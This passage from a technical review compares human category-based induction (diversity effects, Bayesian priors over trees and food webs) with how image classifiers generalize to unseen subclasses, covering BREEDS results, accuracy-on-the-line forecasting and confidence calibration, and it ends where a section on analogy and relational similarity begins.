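| Argument predicted to be stronger | Argument predicted to be weaker | Mean ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Gazelles, therefore lions | Lions, therefore gazelles | 4.69 and 4.12 |
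| Bananas, therefore monkeys | Mice, therefore monkeys | 4.69 and 4.50, not significant |
| Sparrows and dogs, therefore living things | Sparrows and seeds, therefore living things | 4.10 and 3.89 |
| Grain, therefore mice and hawks | Grain, therefore hawks | 4.25 and 3.65 |
| Humans, therefore oaks | Humans and mosquitoes, therefore oaks | 3.79 and 4.19, reversed |
| Penguins and frogs, therefore giraffes | Penguins and polar bears, therefore giraffes | 4.70 and 4.37 |
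| Chickens, therefore cows and pigs | Chickens, therefore cows | 6.55 and 5.83 |
| Brown bears, therefore buffalo | Brown, polar and grizzly bears, therefore buffalo | 5.17 and 4.63 |

Six of the eight predictions held. Two of the six involve errors of logic, since it cannot be more likely that mice and hawks both have a property than that hawks have it. Mentioning the mice presumably helps people see how something in grain could reach a hawk.

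The two exceptions to diversity (the arguments with sparrows and with penguins) are statistically significant but small, at 0.21 and 0.33 points on a nine-point scale. They also vary a lot between arguments, and the theory predicts their average direction better than it predicts any single case. Sparrows and seeds scored 3.65 as evidence about all living things, far below the 5.88 for sparrows and dogs. Rabbits eat lettuce just as sparrows eat seeds, but rabbits and lettuce scored 6.00, above the 5.06 for rabbits and zebras, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

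### Does knowledge refute diversity or override it?

Psychologists in Britain later re-examined the exception involving penguins, in which two otherwise different animals share a conspicuous feature such as a cold habitat. They used the same animals but made the conclusion of every argument about all animals. Seventy-two people judged the strength of the arguments, and 45 others rated how similar the animals in each pair were. As before, people judged the argument from penguins and eagles to be stronger than the one from penguins and polar bears. But the raters considered penguins more similar to polar bears (4.18 on a nine-point scale) than to eagles (3.18), so penguins and eagles were the more diverse pair and the result fit the diversity principle. Across 13 arguments, pairs rated more similar tended to make weaker arguments (r = −0.86).

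The dispute is about the similarity ratings. In *A Relevance Theory of Induction*, 15 of 20 Belgian research assistants picked penguins and eagles as the more similar pair when told to ignore associations. The British team later gave the same instructions to a new group, who still chose the pairs with the shared feature 65 per cent of the time.

The British psychologists accept that the causal exceptions, such as sparrows and seeds, are real, but argue that people follow the diversity principle unless they know something more specific, so these cases don't refute it. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the principle harder to use for prediction. A forecaster has to count habitat as part of similarity to predict people's judgements about penguins and polar bears, and has to anticipate that people will think about food in the case of sparrows and seeds. Medin, Gentner and Goldstone describe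 a broader complaint of this kind, that similarity is too flexible to explain how people's concepts work. Han and colleagues also found no diversity effect with unfamiliar properties, so a lack of specific knowledge doesn't guarantee one.

Another result from the British team complicates the findings of Heit and Rubinstein. The team tested arguments that a property shared by two animals, such as whales and bears or whales and tuna, holds for all animals. Pairs that differed more in anatomy made stronger arguments, even when the experimenters described the property as behavioural. Differences in behaviour had almost no effect. Changing the property may therefore alter inferences from one animal to another without altering inferences to a whole category.

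### Hypotheses as sets of categories

Bayesian models try to bring background knowledge and evidence into a single calculation. A hypothesis is a set of categories that might have the property, and the prior is the probability of each hypothesis before any evidence. Each example eliminates the hypotheses that leave it out. The probability that some target category has the property is then

P(target | examples) = (total prior of hypotheses containing the examples and the target) / (total prior of hypotheses containing the examples)

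Kemp and Tenenbaum illustrate this with cheetahs, lions, gorillas and monkeys, which form 16 possible sets. Their prior assigns a probability of 0.20 each to "all four" and "none", 0.08 each to the two cats and the two primates, 0.01 to each mixed pair, and 0.05 to each single species and each set of three. These numbers determine whether cheetahs and lions or cheetahs and monkeys are better evidence that all four species have the property.

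| Hypotheses still possible | After cheetahs and lions | After cheetahs and monkeys |
|---|---|---|
| All four species | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Only the two observed species | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| The two observed species and one other (two sets) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Probability that all four have the property | 0.20 / 0.38 = 0.53 | 0.20 / 0.31 = 0.65 |

Cheetahs and monkeys are better evidence because they rule out the narrow but fairly likely hypothesis that only cats have the property. The diversity effect follows without a separate coverage term.

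Fifty species form more than a thousand trillion possible sets, too many for anyone to assign each a prior probability by hand. Kemp and Tenenbaum generate the prior from a structure that relates the categories and a process that spreads properties over that structure. For anatomical properties, they use a tree of species in which neighbours usually share a property, though exceptions are allowed. For diseases, they use a food web. Each species can catch the disease from an outside source with probability b, and each link passes it from prey to predator with probability t.

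Consider a food web with only gazelles and lions, where b = 0.1 and t = 0.6, the values Kemp and Tenenbaum used in their experiments. If gazelles have the disease, lions avoid it only if they catch it neither elsewhere nor from gazelles. The probability of that is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so the probability that lions have the disease is 0.64. If lions have the disease, they may have caught it elsewhere, and the probability that gazelles have it is 0.064 / 0.154, or 0.42. The similarity between gazelles and lions is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain this difference.

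### How people think the examples were chosen

The calculation for the four species assumes that someone picked the examples without regard to the property and then checked whether they had it. Suppose instead that the examples are drawn at random from the species that have the property. A hypothesis containing n species then gives each example a probability of 1/n, so every example that fits both a small set and a large one makes the small set more probable relative to the large one. If all four species had the property, seeing only cats would be something of a coincidence. The table shows the results under both assumptions, using the same prior.

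| Inference | Examples picked regardless of the property | Examples drawn from species with the property |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetahs and lions, therefore all four | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Cheetahs and monkeys, therefore all four | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Cheetahs, therefore monkeys | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Cheetahs and lions, therefore monkeys | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Under the second assumption, the diverse pair's advantage grows from 12 to 19 percentage points, mostly because the two cats become much weaker evidence. The assumption also determines whether adding lions to cheetahs strengthens or weakens the inference to monkeys. Such a weakening would explain why three kinds of bear are worse evidence about buffalo than one kind.

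These models therefore predict that people's beliefs about sampling will change the size of the diversity effect. *A Relevance Theory of Induction* similarly predicts that the effects it describes will fade if people think the premises came from a source such as an alphabetical list.

An experiment in Sanjana and Tenenbaum's *Bayesian Models of Inductive Generalization* provides some indirect evidence. 24 people were told to imagine that they were training as vets and seeing animals with newly diagnosed diseases. They thought horses were more likely to get a disease after one case in a chimp than after three. The difference was small, but it appeared for all five species tested. The second sampling assumption predicts a difference in this direction, whereas a formula that uses only the most similar example predicts none. However, everyone heard the same story, so the experiment does not show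 whether a different belief about sampling would have changed the answers. It also did not test diversity directly, because it compared a single case with repeated cases of the same species.

### Do structured priors fit better?

Sanjana and Tenenbaum built their hypotheses from a tree of ten mammals, made by clustering people's similarity judgements. A hypothesis could be one cluster or a combination of two or three, and combinations had lower priors. This model fitted the 1990 rankings by Osherson and colleagues, and the new data about vets, better than a similarity-coverage model based on the same judgements. Sanjana and Tenenbaum call the advantage "moderate but consistent". The predictions became much worse when they replaced the tree with the real evolutionary tree of the ten species, so how people group the animals was more useful for predicting their inferences than how the animals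 are actually related.

Kemp and Tenenbaum learned their tree from ratings of 85 features for 50 species. On the 45 arguments about all mammals, the tree model's predictions correlated with people's rankings at 0.90. The older similarity-coverage model reached 0.79 with the same features and 0.88 with people's own similarity ratings. On four other sets of arguments about mammals, the tree model scored between 0.85 and 0.96, and the similarity-coverage model with people's ratings scored between 0.93 and 0.95. For ordinary biological properties, the similarity-coverage model does about as well as the tree model when it uses people's similarity ratings.

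Larger differences appear with other properties. Kemp and Tenenbaum told 20 people that a type of Native American artefact lies under certain American cities, then asked where else archaeologists would find it. They also modelled experiments in which people studied a food web and then reasoned about a disease or a gene. The table shows correlations between the models' predictions and people's judgements.

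| Inference | Tree | Map or food web |
|---|---|---|
| Artefacts under Minneapolis | 0.48 | 0.78 (map) |
| Artefacts under Houston | 0.39 | 0.73 (map) |
| Artefacts under all large cities | 0.67 | 0.82 (map) |
| Disease, island species | 0.23 | 0.83 (food web) |
| Disease, mammals | 0.20 | 0.80 (food web) |
| Gene, island species | 0.89 | 0.33 (food web) |
| Gene, mammals | 0.90 | −0.08 (food web) |

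The disease and gene results are the clearest evidence against a single fixed measure of similarity. Both involve the same species, yet the tree predicts judgements about genes well and judgements about diseases badly, while the food web does the reverse.

The results for cities also show a weakness in the idea of coverage. On arguments about all large cities, the similarity-coverage model's correlation was only 0.41, although its similarities came from maps the participants had drawn. The model rates Denver, Durham and Seattle as better evidence than Boston, Orlando and San Francisco, because centrally located cities are close to many others. Intuitively, cities around the edge give better evidence about the whole country. Kemp and Tenenbaum's Bayesian model, using the same similarities, had a correlation of 0.86.

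### Can a freely chosen prior fit anything?

*A Relevance Theory of Induction* objects that Bayesian models are less able to make predictions in advance, because they don't give a definite answer until someone measures what people expect about a property. Kemp and Tenenbaum concede that in the extreme case, where modellers may use assumptions of any complexity, some Bayesian model will probably fit any set of judgements. They reply that a plausible model has few free parameters and agrees with common sense about its subject.

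Their experiments offer a stronger defence. The researchers learned the tree of mammals from the animals' features, not from the inferences they wanted to predict, and kept its one smoothness parameter at the same value throughout. For the food web, they used the one participants had studied. With the structures fixed this way, a model can fail, and the tree did fail to predict inferences about diseases.

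The tree model also fails to predict the typicality effect, one of the most reliable in people. It gives every species the same prior chance of having a property, 0.5, so every species is equally good evidence about all mammals. In the example with four species, any single one raises the probability of "all four" to 0.40. Kemp and Tenenbaum can reproduce the effect by assuming that people read "all" as "virtually all", which might also explain the inclusion fallacy. This assumption is plausible, but it adjusts the model to fit effects that psychologists had already found.

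The objection is stronger for threshold properties, because Kemp and Tenenbaum placed animals on the scale using people's ratings of how likely each animal was to have the property. The model's predictions correlated highly with judgements of argument strength (0.88 to 0.96), but its inputs were already close to those judgements.

Kemp and Tenenbaum also chose the structures themselves, a tree for genes and a food web for diseases, and they acknowledge that their framework does not explain how people make this choice. They sketch an approach for cases where the wording gives no clue. Someone who expects about half the arguments in an experiment to be strong could infer the kind of property from each argument. In "horses have property P, therefore zebras do", P is probably anatomical, because the argument would then be strong. In "gazelles have property P, therefore lions do", P is more likely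 to be a disease. They leave testing this idea to future work.

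## How image classifiers handle unseen subclasses of a known class

An image classifier that learned the label "dog" from only poodles and terriers may later receive a photograph of a Dalmatian, which it should also label "dog". The problem resembles the one Rips gave his students, who had to extend a fact about one species to another. This kind of generalization is easier to study in machines, because researchers can choose exactly which breeds to include in the training set.

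In this literature, a broad category such as "dog" is a superclass and the breeds are its subclasses. A subpopulation shift occurs when the subgroups within a class, or their frequencies, differ between training and deployment. It is a hierarchy shift when a category tree defines the subgroups and the new subgroups come from branches absent in training.

### Building a test from a dictionary

The best-known tests of this kind are in *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2021). *BREEDS* starts from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes. Each class is an entry in WordNet, a lexical database that arranges word meanings from general to specific, so a tree already connects the classes.

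The WordNet tree was unsuitable as it stood because it groups objects by meaning rather than appearance. For example, it puts umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings", though they look nothing alike. Its level of detail is also uneven. The branch for dogs is 25 times larger than the branch for cats, so two entries at the same depth can differ greatly in specificity. An entry can also have several parents, which would put some photographs in two superclasses. Santurkar and colleagues revised the tree by hand, grouping objects by appearance and placing categories of similar specificity at the same distance from the root.

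To make a test, the researchers choose a depth in the revised tree. Each category at that depth becomes a superclass, and the ImageNet classes below it become its subclasses. The researchers then randomly assign half of these subclasses to training and half to testing. The model learns to predict only the superclass, so the correct answer for every test photograph is among the labels it was trained on. A shallow depth gives broad superclasses with many varied subclasses, which makes the test harder.

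The four standard tasks are Entity-13, Entity-30, Living-17 and Nonliving-26. The two Entity tasks have broad superclasses drawn from the whole tree. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 have narrower superclasses, each with two subclasses for training and two for testing. All the photographs come from one collection, so differences in how people gathered or labelled them should contribute little to any loss of accuracy. This is an advantage over tests that compare two separately collected datasets.

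### How much accuracy the models lose

In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) tested five network designs on two of these tasks and on other collections with the same structure. They trained the networks from scratch because a pretrained network might already have seen the held-out subclasses. The table gives their results for ResNet-50, a widely used design from the mid-2010s.

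| Test | Superclasses | Subclasses in training / held out | Accuracy on seen subclasses | Accuracy on unseen subclasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 17 | 34 / 34 | 89.2% | 56.8% |
| Nonliving-26 | 26 | 52 / 52 | 84.0% | 45.3% |
| ImageNet-25 | 25 | 383 / 3,872 | 91.0% | 60.7% |
| iNaturalist (orders of living things) | 25 | 3,427 / 3,427 | 76.2% | 63.6% |

The photographs of seen subclasses were also new to the networks, so the first accuracy column already measures ordinary generalization. On unseen subclasses, accuracy fell another 30 to 39 points in the three tests built from ImageNet. The networks still did far better than guessing, which would be right about 6 per cent of the time on Living-17. They had learned something about each superclass that applies beyond the subclasses used in training, but much less than their accuracy on those subclasses suggests. The drop was no smaller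 for newer designs, at 37 points for a vision transformer and 32 for a ConvNeXt network on Living-17.

Santurkar and colleagues also tested people on their tasks and found that the same change made no significant difference to human performance. This shows that the photographs contain enough information and that the superclasses make sense to people. It is weaker evidence that people generalize better than classifiers from the same examples, because participants had presumably seen most of these animals and objects before.

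Santurkar and colleagues also tried training methods that make networks less sensitive to corrupted images, such as adding noise during training. Many of them slightly improved accuracy on unseen subclasses, sometimes while lowering it on the original ones. These gains were much smaller than the ones the same methods produce on corrupted images.

Retraining the network's last layer on labelled photographs of the new subclasses recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Since the last layer turns the network's internal features into a label, this suggests that the features leave out some of the information needed to recognize, for example, a Dalmatian as a dog. In the terms that Shah and colleagues use for goals, part of the failure is a lack of capability, which a little tuning does not fix.

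### Missing subclasses and other subpopulation shifts

Most methods for dealing with subpopulation shift address subgroups that are rare in training rather than absent from it. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) separates four basic types of shift. The examples in the table are only illustrations.

| Type | What happens in training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute goes with a label, but won't in deployment | Waterbirds nearly always appear over water |
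| Attribute imbalance | Some attributes are much rarer than others | Few of the photographs were taken at night |
| Class imbalance | Some labels are much rarer than others | There are thousands of dogs and only fifty cats |
| Attribute generalization | Some attributes never appear | There are no Dalmatians |

To explain how these shifts affect a classifier, Yang and colleagues treat each input x as a combination of core features, which determine its label y, and attributes a, which do not. The probability of a label is then a product of three factors:

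P(y | x) = [P(core | y) / P(core)] × [P(a | y, core) / P(a | core)] × P(y)

The first factor is the evidence from the core features, which the analysis assumes stays the same in deployment. The second is the influence of the attributes, which a spurious correlation distorts. If waterbirds nearly always appear over water, a watery background raises the probability of "waterbird" for any bird. The third is how common each label is, which class imbalance distorts.

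When an attribute is absent from training, the second factor's numerator and denominator are both zero. The data therefore don't determine this factor, and the classifier's behaviour depends on what it learned from other cases. This formally describes the situation of the invoice assistant that has never seen a self-approved bill. Separating core features from attributes is also less natural for subclasses than for backgrounds. We can photograph the same bird over land or water, but a dog's breed affects almost everything about how it looks.

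Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 learning methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the subgroup where it performs worst. The better methods helped a great deal with spurious correlations and class imbalance, even without subgroup labels. On a set of chest X-rays, the best method raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7 per cent with ordinary training to 75.8 per cent. On Living-17, the best method raised it from 27.7 to 33.1 per cent, and several methods did worse than ordinary training.

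The most successful methods give rare groups more weight when training the last layer. This works when the network already has useful features but its last layer relies on the wrong ones. It can't work for a subgroup with no training examples, because there is nothing to reweight. Yang and colleagues found that rebalancing either the features or the last layer slightly lowered average accuracy across the datasets with missing subgroups.

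Pretraining on larger image collections consistently raised worst-group accuracy. It is unclear how much of this gain is generalization, since a larger collection is also more likely to contain the attributes missing from the later training set.

### More kinds of dog in training

Su and colleagues found the smallest loss on iNaturalist, where training included an average of more than a hundred species per order. On ImageNet-25, the number of training subclasses varies from 1 to 117 across superclasses, which allows superclasses to be compared within one test.

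| Superclass | Subclasses in training | Accuracy on seen subclasses | Accuracy on unseen subclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 117 | 98.7% | 96.0% |
| Bird | 34 | 97.7% | 91.3% |
| Fish | 11 | 94.3% | 81.3% |
| Vegetable | 11 | 93.3% | 49.7% |
| Footwear | 4 | 86.7% | 59.7% |
| Big cat | 3 | 96.0% | 5.3% |
| Fungus | 1 | 70.9% | 17.3% |

Networks generally classified unseen subclasses more accurately when the superclass had more subclasses in training. Overconfidence, the amount by which a network's average confidence on unseen subclasses exceeded its accuracy, also tended to fall as the number of training subclasses rose (rank correlation −0.82). Adding accuracy on seen subclasses did not improve this prediction. A developer who tested only seen subclasses would have rated big cats above fish.

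More subclasses usually means more photographs, so Su and colleagues ran a controlled version in which each superclass had the same number of training images, spread over one, two, three or four subclasses. Accuracy on unseen subclasses was 26.1 per cent with one training subclass, 35.9 with two, 44.4 with three and 45.8 with four. The variety of the images therefore matters independently of their number. This is the clearest support so far for the intuition behind coverage, which was hard to confirm in people.

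The number of subclasses is a crude measure of coverage. Three breeds of terrier count the same as a terrier, a greyhound and a pug. The number also doesn't explain why fish did so much better than vegetables, although both had 11 subclasses, or why big cats did so badly. The 25 superclasses include both "cat" and "big cat", and a network that has seen few examples of either may well put the boundary between them in the wrong place. If so, the forecast for a superclass also depends on what the other superclasses are, which neither the count nor the similarity-coverage formula includes. Su and colleagues also tried measuring the spread of a superclass's examples in the network's own feature space, but found that it had no predictive value.

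### Distance in the category tree

Counting subclasses ignores how different the new ones are from the old. Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning*, used WordNet to measure this. Their benchmark, ImageNet-CoG, treats the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes as seen and takes unseen ones from the full collection of almost 22,000. They define the similarity of two categories as

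similarity(c₁, c₂) = 2 × IC(A) / (IC(c₁) + IC(c₂))

where A is the most specific category that contains both. IC(c), the information content of a category, is −log p(c), and p(c) is the share of all categories in the tree that fall under c. Narrow categories have high information content, and the root of the tree, which contains everything, has none.

Suppose a tree has 1,024 categories, of which 8 fall under "cat" and 128 under "carnivore". Using base-2 logarithms, the information content is 7 for "cat", 3 for "carnivore" and 10 for a single breed with nothing below it. Two breeds of cat then have a similarity of 2 × 7 / 20 = 0.7. If "carnivore" is the narrowest category that contains both a cat breed and a dog breed, their similarity is 2 × 3 / 20 = 0.3. A cat and a teapot share only the root, so their similarity is zero.

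Sariyildiz and colleagues scored each of 5,146 unseen categories by its similarity to the closest of the 1,000 seen classes, and used this score as the category's similarity to the training set. This is the similarity part of the similarity-coverage model without the coverage part. They ranked the categories by score and formed five levels of 1,000 categories each, from the nearest to the most distant.

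They then tested 31 networks. For each level, they kept each network fixed and trained a linear classifier on its features, using labelled photographs of the new categories. Every network's accuracy fell at each step from the nearest level to the most distant. Other measures of distance, including one based on how words occur in text, gave similar results.

The result supports using distance in a category tree to predict whether old features remain useful for learning new categories, since the linear classifiers learned those categories from labelled examples. It doesn't show whether a classifier would put an unfamiliar category under the right existing label, which is what BREEDS tests. The decline is also an average over 1,000 categories per level, and distant categories may be harder to tell apart for reasons unrelated to the training set.

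The ranking of the networks also changed with distance from the seen classes. Two transformers about the size of ResNet-50 clearly beat it on the seen classes but did slightly worse than it at the most distant level. Training methods that blend images or labels improved accuracy on seen classes but not on unseen ones. Networks trained without labels did better relative to the others as distance grew, and one of them, DINO, was among the best at the most distant level despite its modest size. Sariyildiz and colleagues think the methods that lost their advantage had overfitted to the seen classes.

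A category tree cannot measure a change in surroundings when the category stays the same. *MetaShift* (2022) covers that case with 12,868 sets of photographs from 410 classes, each showing one class in a particular context. It provides a distance score between any two sets, so researchers can train a model on some contexts and test it on others that are near or far. Photographs of cats on a sofa and cats in the snow have no distance between them in a tree of animals, but they may be far apart in MetaShift.

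### Forecasting which model will do better

A developer choosing between two models only needs to know which will do better after the shift, and accuracy on familiar data is often a good guide. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared accuracy before and after a shift for a wide range of models, using standard image sets, satellite photographs, wildlife camera images and other data. The two accuracies were strongly correlated across model designs, training set sizes and lengths of training. Santurkar and colleagues had seen the same tendency on BREEDS.

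The points fall closest to a straight line after a probit transformation, which converts an accuracy into the corresponding point on a bell curve:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy after the shift) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy before the shift) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns 50 per cent into 0, 84 per cent into about 1 and 98 per cent into about 2. The slope a and the intercept b depend on the shift and are the same for every model.

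Su and colleagues' results on Living-17 fit this formula well. The last column of the table uses a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1.03.

| Network | Seen subclasses | Unseen subclasses | Unseen, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 79.8% | 42.5% | 42.3% |
| AlexNet | 86.8% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 89.2% | 56.8% | 58.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 89.4% | 57.3% | 58.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.1% | 61.4% | 60.2% |

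The formula is within 1.5 points for every network, whereas subtracting the average loss of 32.7 points from each would be off by up to 4.5 points. The intercept was chosen to fit these same five networks, so this illustrates the formula but doesn't test it. The order of the networks doesn't depend on fitting, and it is the same for seen and unseen subclasses. This also holds on Nonliving-26 and iNaturalist, while on ImageNet-25 only AlexNet and the transformer swap places.

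The intercept is the weak point of this method as a forecast. It measures how damaging the shift is, and a developer can find it only by testing some models on the shifted data. After testing a few models on the held-out subclasses, the developer can predict how a new model will do on them, but has to repeat the tests for a new set of subclasses. The predictor of AI agents' success in *Divergent Paths* had a similar limit.

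*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) shows how to estimate the line without labelling photographs from the new setting. Where accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of models give the same answer tends to follow nearly the same line, and this rate can be measured without knowing the right answers.

Miller and colleagues found a weaker correlation between the two accuracies for some artificial corruptions of small images and for tissue slides from different hospitals. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the correlation can even become negative when training labels contain errors and the inputs contain many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the true label. A model that fits the wrong labels may come to depend on these features and lose accuracy when they change. They proved a lower bound on a linear classifier's error after the shift under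 such conditions.

The choice of metric also matters. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of cases given a label that actually belong to it. A model that rarely misses a disease in any group of patients may wrongly diagnose more healthy people.

Some kinds of model are more accurate on unseen subclasses than their accuracy on seen ones would predict. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) tested classifiers that learn to generate images of each class and then choose the label under which a given image is most probable. When matched with ordinary classifiers for accuracy on seen subclasses, they were more accurate on unseen ones, by a little on Living-17 and by much more on Entity-30.

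### Scoring the mistakes a model makes

Vision-language models, which learn from images with captions instead of a fixed list of labels, are the largest known exception to the line. One version of CLIP, an early model of this kind, correctly classifies 57.9 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 73.3 per cent for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. On paintings, cartoons and other renditions of the same classes, CLIP reaches 56.2 per cent and the ResNet-50 reaches 36.1 per cent.

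Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*, proposed a predictor that works for both kinds of model. It ignores how many mistakes a model makes on ordinary photographs and measures how bad they are. Calling a cat a dog is a smaller mistake than calling it a car, because cats and dogs share a more specific ancestor in WordNet. For a true class y and a predicted class y′, the distance is

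D(y′, y) = IC(y) − IC(lowest common ancestor of y and y′)

and a model's score is the average of D over its wrong answers. The reasoning is that mistakes reveal which features a model uses. A model that recognises ostriches by their long legs and necks will sometimes confuse them with cranes or flamingos. One that relies on the grass behind them may answer "lion", and will be in trouble when an ostrich appears somewhere else.

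Shi and colleagues tested 75 models, 36 trained on labels and 39 on captions. For each shift, the table shows R², the share of the variation in post-shift accuracy that each predictor accounts for.

| Shifted version of ImageNet | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet | Distance of mistakes on ordinary ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs collected in the same way | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Sketches | 0.08 | 0.82 |
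| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 got them wrong | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Objects in unusual positions and settings | 0.27 | 0.92 |

On the four larger shifts, the distance of a model's mistakes is a far better predictor than its accuracy. In a forecasting test on these sets, forecasts from mistake distance were off by an average of 5 to 11 percentage points, compared with 18 to 28 for forecasts from accuracy.

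These figures partly reflect the mixture of models. Among models trained only on labels, or only on captions, ordinary accuracy was already a good predictor for most of the sets. It fails on the mixture because the two families follow separate lines, so a measure that mainly distinguished the families would also score well here. None of these shifts introduces new subclasses, so we don't yet know how well the severity of mistakes predicts accuracy on BREEDS.

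Two further experiments suggest that the tree contains useful information. When Shi and colleagues replaced WordNet with trees made by clustering a model's own features, the predictions for the four larger shifts became somewhat worse but were still clearly better than those based on plain accuracy. They also retrained the last layer of several networks with labels that gave partial credit to classes near the right one. This raised accuracy on the four shifted sets, mostly by less than three points, and changed it little on ordinary photographs.

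In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) argue that vision models miss part of the hierarchy in human concepts, which runs from fine distinctions between similar things to coarse ones such as animals and vehicles. They trained a teacher model to imitate human similarity judgements, then used it to fine-tune existing vision models. The resulting models agreed better with people at several levels of abstraction and were more robust under distribution shift. This is evidence that training on human similarity judgements is useful. A forecaster would still need to show that a model's agreement with people, measured beforehand, predicts how it handles a particular new category.

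### Forecasting which cases will fail

A user who knows only that a model will be right on 57 per cent of unseen subclasses cannot tell which photographs it will get wrong. The obvious signal is the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. In a well-calibrated model, answers given with 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time.

Confidence is a poor signal of this kind of shift. Su and colleagues found that ResNet-50's accuracy on Living-17 was 32 points lower on unseen subclasses than on seen ones, but its average confidence fell only from 93.4 to 84.4 per cent. Across all their datasets and networks, accuracy fell by 7 to 40 points and confidence by 2 to 16. On unseen big cats, average confidence was about 80 points higher than accuracy.

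Su and colleagues found that classifiers lost less confidence on unseen subclasses than on equally difficult corrupted images. They corrupted photographs of seen subclasses with blur, noise and similar effects, and adjusted the strength until accuracy fell as much as it did on unseen subclasses. Confidence fell by an average of 17.3 points on the corrupted photographs and 9.9 points on the unseen subclasses. This may be because a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar animal looks more like the training images than a blurred photograph does.

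Confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On seen subclasses of Living-17, a randomly chosen correct prediction had higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one 93 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent on unseen subclasses. Because 75 per cent is still much better than chance, checking the least confident answers first will find some of the errors. But a confidence threshold chosen on seen subclasses would let through many more errors than expected.

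Temperature scaling, the usual correction for overconfidence, makes a model's probabilities less extreme by dividing the scores they are computed from by a constant. A constant fitted to seen subclasses reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy on unseen ones by 18 to 57 per cent, depending on the dataset. A larger constant, fitted to the unseen subclasses, nearly closed the gap but made the model underconfident on seen ones. Using the larger constant only for unseen subclasses would require knowing which images show them.

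Su and colleagues tested whether standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs could identify images from unseen subclasses. Flagging low-confidence predictions caught only 12 to 16 per cent of these images on the ImageNet tests and 6 per cent on iNaturalist, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of images from seen subclasses. Another method, which measures how far an image lies from the training classes in the network's feature space, did slightly worse than chance. This is probably because a network trained to label all breeds simply as "dog" learns to ignore the differences between them, so its features for a new breed, or for anything it misclassifies as a dog, resemble those for the breeds in its training data.

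How well this distance detects unseen subclasses depends on how the network was trained. Su and colleagues also used features from a network pretrained on the 1,000 detailed ImageNet classes, which included none of the held-out subclasses. With these features, the distance ranked an unseen-subclass image as more unusual than a seen-subclass one 75 per cent of the time, up from 45 per cent. The loss of accuracy fell only from 30 to 28 points, so the detailed labels helped much more with detecting unfamiliar subclasses than with classifying them.

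Large models trained on web images are harder to test this way. Sariyildiz and colleagues warned that they could not tell whether CLIP and similar models had already seen the supposedly new categories, and later training sets are even larger. Su and colleagues say it is untested whether vision-language models are equally overconfident on unseen subclasses.

Broad benchmarks fill little of this gap. *ODP-Bench* (2025) uses 29 datasets to compare methods for predicting a model's accuracy after a distribution shift, and notes that earlier work seldom included subpopulation shifts. It includes three datasets with such shifts, of birds, faces and chest X-rays, and tests on the worst subgroup of each. In the versions that Yang and colleagues describe, every subgroup has training examples, though the smallest bird subgroup has only 56. A method could therefore do well on all three without having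 to predict how a model will handle a subclass it has never seen.

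## How people and models handle familiar elements in new relations

A photograph of an unfamiliar breed looks new in some way, but the only new thing about the self-approved invoice is that the approver is also the payee.

### Shared attributes and shared relations

*Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) distinguishes attributes, which describe one thing (the sun is yellow), from relations, which connect two or more (the planets revolve around the sun). When people compare an atom to the solar system, they carry over the relations, so they infer that electrons revolve around the nucleus but not that the nucleus is yellow. Gentner also argued that people prefer to carry over relations that belong to a connected system, such as a chain of causes, rather than isolated ones. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) likewise separates analogy from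 other reasoning by similarity because analogy depends on shared structure rather than shared features.

In these terms, the self-approved invoice matches earlier invoices in its attributes but not in its relations. Experiments suggest that people can rely on different kinds of similarity at different steps of a task.

### Solving a problem with a story about something else

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave people a puzzle about a patient with an inoperable tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined, and only small groups can pass safely, so the general splits the army into groups that arrive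 by different roads at the same time.

Rates varied between experiments, but roughly 10 per cent of people found the solution without a story, 30 per cent after reading the story, and 75 per cent after reading it and being told that it might help. The experimenters didn't tell them how to use the story, so most participants were able to apply the general's plan to the tumour, but many didn't think to do so. The hint revealed an existing ability, as the change of prompt does in Shah and colleagues' test of capability. In later experiments, Gick and Holyoak found that people made the connection more often after comparing two different stories with the same solution.

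Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, found that a new story tended to remind people of earlier stories with similar characters and objects. But when asked which stories supported good inferences about each other, the same people favoured those with matching relations.

### Matrix puzzles with held-out combinations

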